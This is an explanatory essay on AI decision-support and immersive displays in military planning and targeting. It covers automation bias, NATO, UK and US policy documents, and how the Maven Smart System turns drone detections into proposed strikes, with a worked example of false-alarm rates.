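# AI and virtual reality in military decision-making, and the risk of over-reliance

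## What decisions do commanders and planners make, and what are these tools meant to help with?

In military decision-making, a commander and a staff of officers turn an order from above into a plan, then change the plan as the situation changes. Armed forces have begun to use two kinds of computer tools for this work, AI decision-support systems and immersive displays. AI decision-support systems gather or analyse information and suggest conclusions or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Immersive displays use either virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces the user's view with a computer-made scene, or augmented reality (AR), which lays computer-made objects or data over the user's view of the real world. Supporters expect these tools to make decisions faster and better informed. Critics and many supporters worry that people will rely on the tools more than their accuracy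 justifies, when a mistake can kill soldiers or civilians.

Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what people in a headquarters do. Suppose an alliance headquarters receives an order to secure a port in a friendly country. Ships carrying an armoured brigade will arrive in nine days. A hostile force with truck-mounted rocket launchers holds the hills above the town, where about 60,000 people live, and one of the port's two quays may be unusable.

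### From an order to a plan

Western armies work through such a problem in a set sequence. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's version, which has seven steps and runs from receipt of the mission to the written order. The sequence in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is much the same, though the steps have different names. The staff works out what the mission requires, develops several courses of action (candidate plans), tests them in a wargame and compares them. The commander then chooses one, and the staff turns it into orders.

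The opening step, mission analysis, is mostly a matter of judging which facts matter and what follows from them. NATO gives the example of a seaport that can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduces that large heavy forces cannot land there quickly. They conclude that supporting troops must go in early to expand the port, that somebody must agree the use of the quays with the host country, and that the plan needs an alternative.

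When facts are missing, the staff makes assumptions. An assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and NATO forbids planners to assume away a critical problem such as the enemy's capabilities. The staff could assume that the second quay is usable, provided it records the assumption as a risk and prepares a branch plan in case it proves false. It could not assume that the launchers will have left by day nine, because that would assume away an enemy capability.

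Much can go wrong at this stage without any machine. The belief about the quay may rest on a week-old photograph, taken before somebody sank a barge alongside. A fisherman's report of the barge may have reached headquarters and sat unread among two thousand others. Such mistakes spread because every later step builds on the analysis. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a US Army handbook, warns that early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues". Kase and colleagues add that the process is slow, taking days or weeks, and that its assumptions are rigid. They call coordinating a modern operation difficult "to the point of humanly impossible". Most of them work for the army laboratory that develops the proposed remedies, which is a reason to discount the phrase somewhat, though the handbook similarly complains of growing complexity.

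Next come the courses of action. Planners start with the enemy's options, in particular the most likely and the most dangerous, and then draft their own. For the port they might propose a night landing of marines directly on the quay, an airborne landing inland followed by an approach by road, or the use of a smaller harbour down the coast. NATO sets five tests, and the staff must repair or drop any plan that fails one of them before the commander sees it:

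- Feasibility: do time, space and resources allow it?
- Acceptability: is the likely gain worth the casualties, the damage and the other costs?
- Completeness and compliance: does the plan cover who, what, when, where and why, and does it follow allied doctrine?
- Exclusivity: does it differ enough from the other plans to make a comparison useful?
- Suitability: does it accomplish the mission and respect the commander's guidance?

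Planners can largely work out whether a plan is feasible through arithmetic about ships, roads and fuel, but they cannot calculate whether it is acceptable, because that depends partly on how much harm to the townspeople the port is worth.

Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group's habit of suppressing doubts in order to agree, weakens planning at this stage. If everyone knows that the general favours the night landing, planners may present the other two plans only as options to reject. The exclusivity test checks whether plans differ enough from one another, so it will not detect a plan that nobody tried to make good.

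Haste also harms planning. When a situation demands immediate action, NATO lets the commander order the staff to develop a single course of action, which leaves no alternatives to compare. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that units short of time often went further and skipped whole steps, and that most trainers thought this was a mistake that often degraded the mission. The problem has persisted. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced a newer army handbook as an attempt to reverse negative planning trends that observers had seen in exercises.

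In the wargame, one team plays the headquarters and another plays the enemy. The marines land, the enemy team answers with rockets fired from a schoolyard, and the headquarters team has to respond. Specialists then judge the probable result, scribes note what the plan lacks, and the next round begins. The hard part is judging how this particular enemy would behave. NATO says the results "do not validate or invalidate" a plan and serve as data points about risk and opportunity. It also cautions that the mathematical models sometimes used to support a wargame simplify reality and can be no better than the figures that go into them. Wargames also require time and people. NATO recommends them "whenever time permits", so they are probably among the first things cut when a deadline is short.

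The staff then compares the surviving plans against criteria the commander set earlier, using prose, ranks or numerical scores as the commander prefers. Scores can hide uncertainty. For example, the night landing might get 7.4 and the southern harbour 7.1 when nobody knows whether the harbour's quay works. The commander can accept the recommended plan, amend it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one, drawing on personal experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice. American officers traditionally called this reasoning the commander's estimate of the situation. Vego (2018) points out in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process* that this term highlights the commander's central role.

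### Choosing what to strike

The targeting cycle runs alongside the plan. It covers the steps from finding a possible target, through checking, approval and strike, to assessing the result. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases. Suppose intelligence officers suspect that a warehouse near the port holds rockets.

The commander first sets the objective, which is to stop rocket fire on the quays, and says what forces may not hit. In the second phase, target development, analysts establish where the warehouse is, what it is used for and why it matters. A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then checks that striking it would serve the objective and comply with the law, and that the sources are accurate and credible. Protected sites such as the hospital next door go on a no-strike list. In the third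 phase, staff match a weapon or some non-lethal means to the target and estimate the harm to people and property nearby. In the fourth, the commander approves a ranked list of targets, and in the fifth, units plan and carry out the strikes. In the final phase, staff assess whether the strike had the intended effect, how it affected civilians, and whether to strike again.

NATO cautions in its doctrine that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it; a legal assessment has to come before any engagement. This caution applies to everything that software does later.

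The cycle suits what NATO calls deliberate targeting, which deals with targets known in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, such as a launcher that pulls out of a barn and will be gone in ten minutes. The same questions then need answers in a fraction of the time, and NATO accepts that a commander may have to take more risk with the most urgent targets. In deliberate targeting, the information can go out of date. The board may have approved the warehouse on sound evidence on Monday, but by Thursday forty families could be sheltering in it. After three days of calling the building "the depot", staff can also easily mistake a lorry delivering flour for one delivering rockets.

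### Where the tools fit

Software for detection and data fusion helps with mission analysis and target development. Detection means finding objects such as vehicles or ships in images, and fusion means combining reports from different sources into a single account. Both are meant to reduce overload and keep information current. At the port, such software might flag the sunken barge in this morning's satellite image and link it to the fisherman's report. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, military use of AI has gone furthest in targeting, where a 20-person US Army team using Palantir's Maven Smart System did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They describe AI's role in the rest of military decision-making as "untapped".

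Other programs propose courses of action. Gallitelli (2025) examines an experimental one, COA-GPT, and argues that such systems should be used as tools, with human judgement remaining indispensable. Kase and colleagues describe army test software that draws suggested routes across a map, with layers for elevation, cover, obstacles and roads. They also explain that planning is harder for a machine than chess or Go because both players of those games can see the whole board, whereas a headquarters has incomplete and sometimes deliberately false information. AI has advanced greatly since they wrote in 2022, but even a highly capable program cannot locate an unseen launcher. A program that drafts ten plans in a minute could still help a hurried staff, and its drafts are not influenced by which plan the general likes. But if all ten rest on the same wrong belief about the quay, the staff has gained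 very little.

Large language models, which are AI models trained on text to answer questions and draft documents, can produce the paperwork involved in every step, including report summaries, briefing notes and first drafts of orders. Their output can also be fluent but false. A summary of three hundred pages on the port might include an unqualified figure for the depth of water at the quay that appears nowhere in those pages.

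Immersive displays are used later in the process. An AR map table suits the wargame and the decision briefing because officers can see the hills in three dimensions and check which quay would be in the line of sight of a launcher on a given ridge. The US Army's Battlespace Visualization and Interaction platform, formerly the Augmented Reality Sandtable, also lets people in different places study the same operation from any viewpoint. VR rehearsal comes after the decision, when the marines can walk along a virtual quay before they land on the real one. These displays need not recommend anything, although Kase and colleagues reported work on connecting AI services to the Army's platform. They can still mislead, however, by showing a week-old position as clearly as one from this morning.

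### Relying on advice, and refusing it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes descriptions, predictions and prescribed courses of action in the advice these tools give. "There are twelve launchers in the hills" is a description, "they will fire at dawn" is a prediction, and "land at the southern harbour" is a prescription. An officer can check the description against a photograph, but checking the prescription means redoing much of the staff work that the tool was supposed to save.

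Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, an officer might order a strike on a warehouse because the software labels it a rocket store, even though live video shows children at the door. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a watch officer ignores a launcher in plain view because no warning has appeared.

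Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, a transport officer might replace the software's unloading times with a personal guess, even though the software has been more accurate in every exercise. Kahn and colleagues give a more serious example, the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

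Correcting one fault does not necessarily produce the other. Kahn and colleagues stress that people free of automation bias may use the system as its designers intended. This is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants. A staff with calibrated trust would accept the software's count of ships on a clear day but send a drone to check it in fog, where the software has miscounted before.

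Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. At the port, the software may nominate a launcher, but nobody fires until a named officer agrees. The officer may spend an hour or four seconds on that decision, depending on the workload and the headquarters' rules.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

In public debate about military AI, these tools are often confused with autonomous weapons, which SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as capable of selecting and applying force. According to the ICRC, once someone has activated such a weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that the headquarters released over the hills to find and destroy launchers by itself would be an autonomous weapon. Software that lists the same launchers on a screen is a decision-support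 system, because a person still has to decide whether to attack any of them.

The ICRC holds that the people who use these tools must comply with the law of war, since the tools cannot, and must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful. It thinks the tools may help reduce civilian harm if they are designed and used appropriately.

Policy makes the same distinction between weapons and advisory software. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, even though such software already influences decisions to kill. SIPRI recommends that states consider whether decision-support systems need their own international process, and that they apply lessons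 about human oversight and accountability from the longer debate on autonomous weapons.

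## What have NATO and defence ministries proposed, and what do they say it will achieve?

NATO calls the overall purpose of these tools cognitive superiority. The term comes from the Warfighting Capstone Concept, a plan for developing allied forces that NATO's leaders adopted in early 2021. NATO (2021) described the plan as the alliance's "Military North Star" towards 2040, and the public version (NATO, 2023) lists cognitive superiority among five priorities. It means understanding potential adversaries and the operating environment, relative to the alliance's own capabilities. Technology is meant to support that understanding so that commanders can anticipate, think, decide and act as well as possible.

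The planners also list six ways in which allied forces should surpass an enemy, and two of them concern decisions. To "out-think" an enemy means to anticipate threats and understand the situation better, and to "out-pace" one means to recognise risks, decide and act faster. These aims can conflict, for example if a headquarters acts quickly and strikes the warehouse near the port on out-of-date information.

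The concept contains no rule for choosing between the two aims. It also offers no evidence that faster staff work or more data produces better decisions, though such evidence is perhaps too much to expect in a vision for 2040. It does not mention over-reliance, and comes closest in a call for exercises and simulations that "build trust in new capabilities and plans". A good exercise should sometimes reduce trust, for example when the software misses a launcher that a sergeant can see.

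NATO's *Why cognitive superiority is an imperative* (2024) defines the aim as understanding faster, more deeply and more broadly than the adversary, and making more effective decisions. It divides the work into three parts. Situational awareness means knowing who is where and in what numbers, such as how many launchers are in the hills. Situational understanding means knowing how those people think and what they intend, such as whether their commander would fire on a crowded town. Cognitive advantage means using both to make decisions that keep the initiative.

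In the article, NATO rates its awareness highly because it can draw on some 70 intelligence services, and it cites the intelligence that the United States shared before Russia invaded Ukraine. Yet it concedes that it arguably did not appreciate the scale and motive of that invasion, and that it struggled to understand the Taliban. If so, its main weakness is in interpreting information, while detection and data-fusion software mostly helps to collect and sort it. The remedies NATO lists fit this diagnosis, since most involve people and organisation: fewer barriers to sharing data, more expertise on adversaries, wargames with unpalatable scenarios and more honest self-criticism. The article gives no test results and no measure of whether NATO has achieved cognitive superiority.

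The related term "cognitive warfare" means trying to influence how other people think and therefore how they act. In its Chief Scientist's report on the subject, NATO gives two purposes for studying human thinking: to improve its own judgement and planning, and to predict or manipulate an adversary's behaviour. NATO often covers decision-making in the same documents as propaganda and neuroscience, so readers have to separate them.

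### The Innovation Hub's workshop

The Innovation Hub, a NATO body that develops ideas with universities and companies, held a three-day meeting on cognition in June 2021. Much of NATO Innovation Hub's *Cognition Workshop* (2021), the record of the meeting, deals with disinformation and brain science. The sessions on decision-making looked first at how groups and individuals make mistakes, then at how AI might help.

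One speaker argued that groups usually settle for poor solutions compared with the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. The speaker quoted an experienced mediator's opinion that most deliberations "can't see the Pareto front with a telescope". In the speaker's account, people propose ideas that suit their own position, attention goes to whoever holds power, and the group is bad at rating the ideas it has. The speaker proposed software that would let participants contribute separately, at different times, to a shared map of options and arguments. Participants would then pick out the worst ideas, which the speaker said was faster and more accurate than looking for the best. AI could search the map for areas the group had neglected.

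This proposal aims to improve judgement. It addresses groupthink by letting planners type objections alone instead of voicing them in front of the general. The speaker said it could also help a single commander who takes advice from many people, but claimed only that a well-run process makes a good answer more likely. The record contains no figures for the improvement.

A second speaker described how individuals decide under pressure. The US Navy had encouraged "snap judgements", in which experienced officers recognise a pattern and act on it. The danger is that an officer seizes on one cue and stops taking in information, especially when tired, frightened or overloaded. The suggested answer was training in the Cynefin framework, a method for identifying the type of problem before responding to it. Participants noted that officers usually receive such training late in their careers. Officers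 can fixate on one cue without a machine, but a machine could make the problem worse, because a red box marked "rocket store" on a screen is the kind of cue that leads people to stop looking for more information.

The workshop participants were cautious about AI, citing its sensitivity to poor data, its dependence on computing power and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches a result. One speaker warned that AI was fragile under attack and that forces could never count on communications good enough to use it constantly. According to the workshop record, AI could support decisions, but people had to discuss its recommendations and make the final choice, especially where lives were at stake. One participant predicted that AI would become "the ultimate decision-maker" if developers kept pushing the technology.

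One exchange shows how easily people can overlook the problem of over-reliance. Somebody asked how to determine whether an AI system was reliable enough to feel comfortable using it. The answer was that people consider AI more reliable when they understand its recommendations, which is why explainable AI had become a popular subject. This explains why a system seems reliable, but not how to determine whether it is. An officer may find the software's explanation of the warehouse clear even if the software is wrong. Calibrated trust requires a record of the system's accuracy, which nobody in the exchange asked for.

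The workshop also heard about three pieces of technology:

- A prototype from NATO's Science and Technology Organization helps commanders keep track of the information they most need. Only a handful of people could operate it. Covid-19 had stopped the researchers from trying it in an allied exercise, and they planned to do so in 2022.
- A VR trainer reads electrical activity in the user's brain through sensors in the headset. The user shoots at targets in three rounds, with distractions and growing time pressure, and rests in a virtual "relaxation room" in between. The system then combines accuracy, decision-making and arousal into one score.
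- An alertness monitor called Neulearn uses brain signals and eye movements to show a ship's officer whether the people on deck are paying attention.

Only the monitor was presented with a figure. According to the presenter, it could tell whether a person was vigilant with 95% accuracy in a Canadian study. That is evidence about attention, and an attentive sailor can still make a bad decision. The presenter thought a false alarm would do little harm on a ship. Missing a lapse in vigilance seems more worrying, since an officer who sees a reassuring dashboard may stop watching the crew. A participant asked whether practising a response to one stimulus in the VR trainer was the opposite of critical thinking. The reply was that some tasks should become automatic, but that routine could be dangerous in others. Planning a landing is surely one of the tasks in which routine could be dangerous.

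### Virtual reality for commanders

The NATO Innovation Hub made a much stronger claim for a separate project on VR in multi-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. On its project page, it says VR can improve communication between senior and junior decision-makers, prepare people mentally before an operation and enable "more intuitive and less error-prone decision making". It repeats the claim in *Partnership Opportunities*.

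The project page lists the status as "Evaluation Report Delivered" but gives none of the report's results. The Hub says that it assessed the "usability and value" of a tool in a test campaign with unclassified military scenarios. Usability does not show whether VR reduces errors in decisions. To test that, comparable officers would have to work through the same scenario on a headset and on an ordinary screen or map, and testers would have to count the mistakes. Without published results, the claim that VR reduces errors remains a hypothesis. The page does not mention whether a vivid display might make officers too confident in what it shows.

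Others have proposed immersive tools for rehearsal and training. In the Atlantic Council's *'Game Out' Decision Making* (2020), a retired British air marshal argued for a "synthetic environment", a virtual world that combines models, data and AI to represent anything from a street to a region. One was then being developed for Britain's Ministry of Defence. Another paper, *Metaverse*, recommended a persistent shared virtual space for training air commanders and their staffs.

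The allies who agreed in October 2025 to build a secure network for immersive multinational training had more modest goals. According to ASDNews' *NATO Allies Cooperate on Next-generation Training Capability* (2025), the network should make training cheaper and more accessible and shorten the time it takes to prepare an exercise. Auditors could check those claims within a year or two, but the claims don't cover whether officers who train on the network will make better decisions.

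### Britain's plans for people and machines

The UK Ministry of Defence's concepts centre published *Human-Machine Teaming* in 2018 to guide policy up to 2035. Its main claim is that future military advantage will come from integrating people and machines so that together they outperform an opponent. The ministry expected better awareness, lighter physical and mental loads, and an "information advantage" covering understanding, decision-making and the tempo of operations. It also expected to put more force on the battlefield without adding a matching number of people.

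Although NATO and British forces had supplied lessons and experiments, the ministry's note bases its opening case mainly on trends in commercial investment and computing. Its foreword calls for a public debate on how far Britain is prepared to "trust" machines, and its central chapter discusses trust and confidence. NATO's capstone concept gives trust less attention.

The note also describes the ministry's weaknesses as a buyer. The ministry wanted enough in-house expertise to understand where AI should be used, but skilled people are scarce and companies pay them far more. Much defence data is fragmented or locked inside suppliers' systems, which makes it difficult to train or test AI systems. This matters for over-reliance because the ministry can't tell its officers how accurate a tool is without testing it.

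Its conclusions apply only to narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and the ministry wrote that they would no longer be valid as AI approached the full range of human abilities. The general-purpose models that armed forces now use are already somewhat more general than the narrow systems of 2018, so parts of the analysis may need redoing. The ministry has since returned to the subject. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), a paper in a series on the future of command, is about how decision-makers in human-machine teams actually decide.

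In 2021 the same centre worked with Germany's Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning on human augmentation, the more radical idea of using science and technology to improve human performance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021) calls people "the weakest link" in war and augmentation "the binding agent" between people and machines. It treats humans as platforms with physical, psychological and social capabilities, including decision-making. It carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy.

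The planners imagined a range of futures up to 2050 and analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each. This method can show what might matter, but not that a technology works. They judged the potentially most transformative technologies, genetic modification and brain interfaces, to be technically immature. Better sleep may be the best-supported proposal in the document. The planners saw large and cheap gains in better sleep, nutrition and hydration, about which armed forces knew surprisingly little.

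In study HFM-297, researchers at NATO's Science and Technology Organization similarly separated augmentation technologies with a track record from those that need more research.

The campaign group Drone Wars called the British and German study "disturbing" in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021). *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), published on the military website Wavell Room, made a narrower objection that laboratory measurements of exoskeletons, frames worn on the body to reduce strain, did not yet translate convincingly into military usefulness. Laboratory results for the VR trainer and the alertness monitor could also fail to carry over to the field.

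### The American strategy of 2026

The United States has gone furthest in setting deadlines for its plans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The order, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), sets up seven projects. Each has a single leader, who must report progress every month and arrange a first demonstration by users within six months.

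Three of the projects concern commanders and planners. Agent Network will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the port example, this covers the steps from the first course of action to the strike on the warehouse. Ender's Foundry will use AI to speed up simulation. GenAI.mil will give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

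Hegseth's main reason is competition. The memorandum states that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth extends the phrase to "speed dominates". The US Department of War's official summary, *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, says the purpose of matching the private sector's pace is to maintain "decision superiority". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*, the department expects stronger decision-making on the battlefield. The memorandum offers no experiment or operational result to support that expectation. It mentions "combat-proven operational data", but as a resource for building AI.

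"Speed" here means both how quickly the department adopts new software and how quickly a commander can decide with it. Most of the orders concern adoption. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the department's programme managers, calls all this an "unambiguous mandate" for adopting AI at wartime speed.

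Fast adoption can improve judgement when the new model is better than the old one, as it often is. But officers learn when to doubt a system by watching it make mistakes, and they have to start learning again when a new version replaces it. A team that has learned that its software miscounts ships in fog, for example, will not know whether next month's version does the same.

The memorandum never mentions over-reliance. Hegseth openly accepts some risk, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system does what its users intend. Imperfect alignment is a fault in the system, while over-reliance is a fault in how people use it. The memorandum also requires tests of whether models are objective, which it says are meant to keep out ideological "tuning", but a model could pass such a test and still recommend the wrong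 position for the launchers.

Some of the incentives could encourage over-reliance. The department will measure how quickly projects deploy software, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and will base future funding mainly on usage and effect. Usage rises whether officers use a tool well or approve its mistakes without checking. Much therefore depends on the definition of mission effect, which the memorandum leaves to the department's chief AI office. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI also face a funding review, even though they would show how well a staff performs without it.

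### Faster decisions or better ones

Four reasons recur across these proposals: speed, information overload, shortage of people and fear of rivals. Only the overload argument is mainly about improving judgement. Software that finds the unread report of the sunken barge will probably improve the plan. But more technology does not always solve overload. Participants in the Innovation Hub's workshop could not agree on a definition of overload, and one presenter suggested showing people less information, chosen to suit their job.

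The case for speed is strongest when an attack leaves almost no time to respond. NATO points out in its article on cognitive superiority that hypersonic missiles arrive within minutes and that cyberattacks come without notice. A slow response to either is useless, even if it is well judged. The case is weaker for a landing nine days away, where staff could use an hour saved by software either to check its assumptions or to decide an hour sooner. NATO and defence ministries rarely specify in their proposals which of these they want.

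Sometimes the delay is valuable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of an American missile attack to be false. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* asks what might have happened if an implant had connected him more closely to the computer that raised the alarm, in order to speed up his decisions. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes was wrong to doubt its machine. In both cases, the decision-makers had very little time to find out whether the machine was right.

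The claim that AI saves people is about productivity, meaning that fewer staff can do the same work. The most striking example is the small Maven targeting team. NATO, which has since adopted Maven, has used similar language, and its magazine NITECH lists an article on "machine speed capability". A smaller team costs less and exposes fewer soldiers to attack, but it also has fewer people who might recognise a building from earlier photographs and object to targeting it.

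Fear of rivals appears in nearly every document. The British and German planners warn that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not observe the same ethical and legal limits. UK Strategic Command's *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021) suggests that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. The argument may be sound, but it would apply equally to a tool that worked badly, since rivals can adopt those too. The fear also tends to reinforce itself. NATO notes that China has cited the 1991 war against Iraq, and the American military technology of that period, as triggers for its own rapid modernisation, and NATO now cites that modernisation as a reason to hurry.

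In its 2018 note, Britain's Ministry of Defence quotes the American analyst Paul Scharre, who expects the winner of the robotics revolution to be whoever "figures out how to best use" the technology, even if somebody else develops it first or has a better version.

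## How does an AI system turn data into a recommendation?

To use a tool well, officers need some idea of how it produces its output. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, although the US government keeps much about it secret, including its budget. Public knowledge of the system comes mainly from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, researchers' interviews with the developers, and the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

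*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two things that people call Maven. Project Maven is a wider Pentagon programme that includes AI models for recognising objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir software in which people see the models' output, combine it with other information and act on it.

### From drone video to office software

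The Pentagon began Project Maven because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work signed the founding memo in April 2017. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the team, which started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He had impressed Work with a $120,000 demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

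By the end of the year the team had sent its software to American special forces in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped. During one American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Google worked on the early algorithms but let its contract lapse in 2019, after employees learned of the work in 2018 and protested. Palantir built the display platform that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day.

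The software then spread through the US armed forces, and NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this status gives a system its own line in the defence budget. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The analyst Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that there was no formal training because Maven had not been a programme of record. If so, tens of thousands of people may have learned on the job when to doubt the system's output.

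Some of Maven's recent growth has been in ordinary staff work. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application and opened the system to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). An Army official quoted by DefenseScoop describes soldiers using Maven and a similar platform for both administrative and operational problems. Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026 and expects the software to generate "possible action options" (Weeks, *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, 2026).

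### Finding a launcher in the video

Suppose a drone over the hills above the port films a launcher pulling out of a barn. The video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. No staff could look through that much material. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

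A computer-vision model does the first search of the images. To build one, people draw boxes around vehicles in thousands of images and label each box, and engineers adjust the model until its boxes and labels mostly match theirs. When the model processes a new frame, it draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a label and a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1. In Maven, the box appears in yellow on the user's screen. A vehicle by a barn, for example, might be labeled "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.83.

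A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if testers have confirmed that about 83 of every 100 objects with this score were launchers. Even then, this holds only for images like the ones they checked. The score reflects how well a patch of pixels fits the patterns in the training images. It does not show who owns the launcher, and a good plywood copy may score as high as a real one.

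Somebody also has to set a threshold, the score above which the software alerts a person. If the threshold is low, the staff will see nearly every launcher, but also many tractors and milk tankers. Raising it reduces these false alarms but makes the staff miss more launchers. A better model reduces both kinds of mistake, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

The harm from this exchange depends on how rare the target is. In an invented example, the drones and satellites can see 20,000 vehicles in and around the port, and 10 of them are launchers.

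| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% |

At the low threshold, the detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,990 vehicles. That 1% is about 200 vehicles, so only 9 of the 209 alerts are real. Checking them at a minute each takes three and a half hours, and by then the launchers will probably have moved. At the high threshold, an officer can check all 26 alerts in under half an hour, but the detector misses four launchers.

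Let *p* be the share of vehicles that are launchers, *h* the share of launchers that the detector flags, and *f* the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false alarms than hits.

If the staff used the same detector on an enemy depot where 50 of 100 vehicles were launchers, they would get 45 correct alerts and perhaps one false alert. An officer who had learned to trust it there would be badly misled in the hills. For the same reason, the figure for Maven's early detections doesn't show how good the models were, because more than half of the alerts would be wrong with either a poor detector or a decent one looking for something rare.

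### From a yellow box to a strike

Maven puts the detection on a map with the other information about the area, which saves analysts a great deal of work. Cukor estimates that they used to spend 97% of their time gathering such data and 3% analysing it.

Fusion can also remove false alarms. Suppose a radar satellite checks the 209 alerts and has the same error rates as the first detector. It will confirm about eight of the nine launchers and only two of the 200 false alarms, so about eight of the ten remaining alerts are real. This works only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a decoy made of wood and sheet metal could fool both. If two reports on the map come from the same drone video, the second adds no new evidence, though a hurried officer may take it as confirmation.

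An analyst checks the label and turns the detection into a proposed target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this step as "left click, right click, left click" in a public demonstration in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

Commanders can then use the software to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). For each target, Maven can also rank the units and weapons that might strike it. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel as criteria in the public demonstrations, and The Decoder cites a *Guardian* report that the software also uses weapon stocks and past performance. Strategic importance is harder to check than distance or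 fuel because it depends on what the commander wants to achieve. A launcher that threatens ships may matter little to a general who is mainly worried about an inland airfield.

For the launcher by the barn, the top suggestion might be a rocket battery that can fire in three minutes. The second might be a drone that needs eight minutes but carries a much smaller warhead. If a family lives in the farmhouse next door, the drone may be the better choice. The staff still has to estimate the likely harm to the family before anyone fires.

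Maven then passes the request up the chain of command for approval. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes this step in its study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. American policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). People also still carry out the other checks in the targeting cycle, including the legal one, but they may not check each item carefully. One officer told Manson of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

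A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war. Public demonstrations probably do make the process look smoother than it is. In DefenseScoop's article on Feinberg's order, a former official was more concerned that Maven could change from a system that proposes targets for people to review into one that commanders use to direct strikes.

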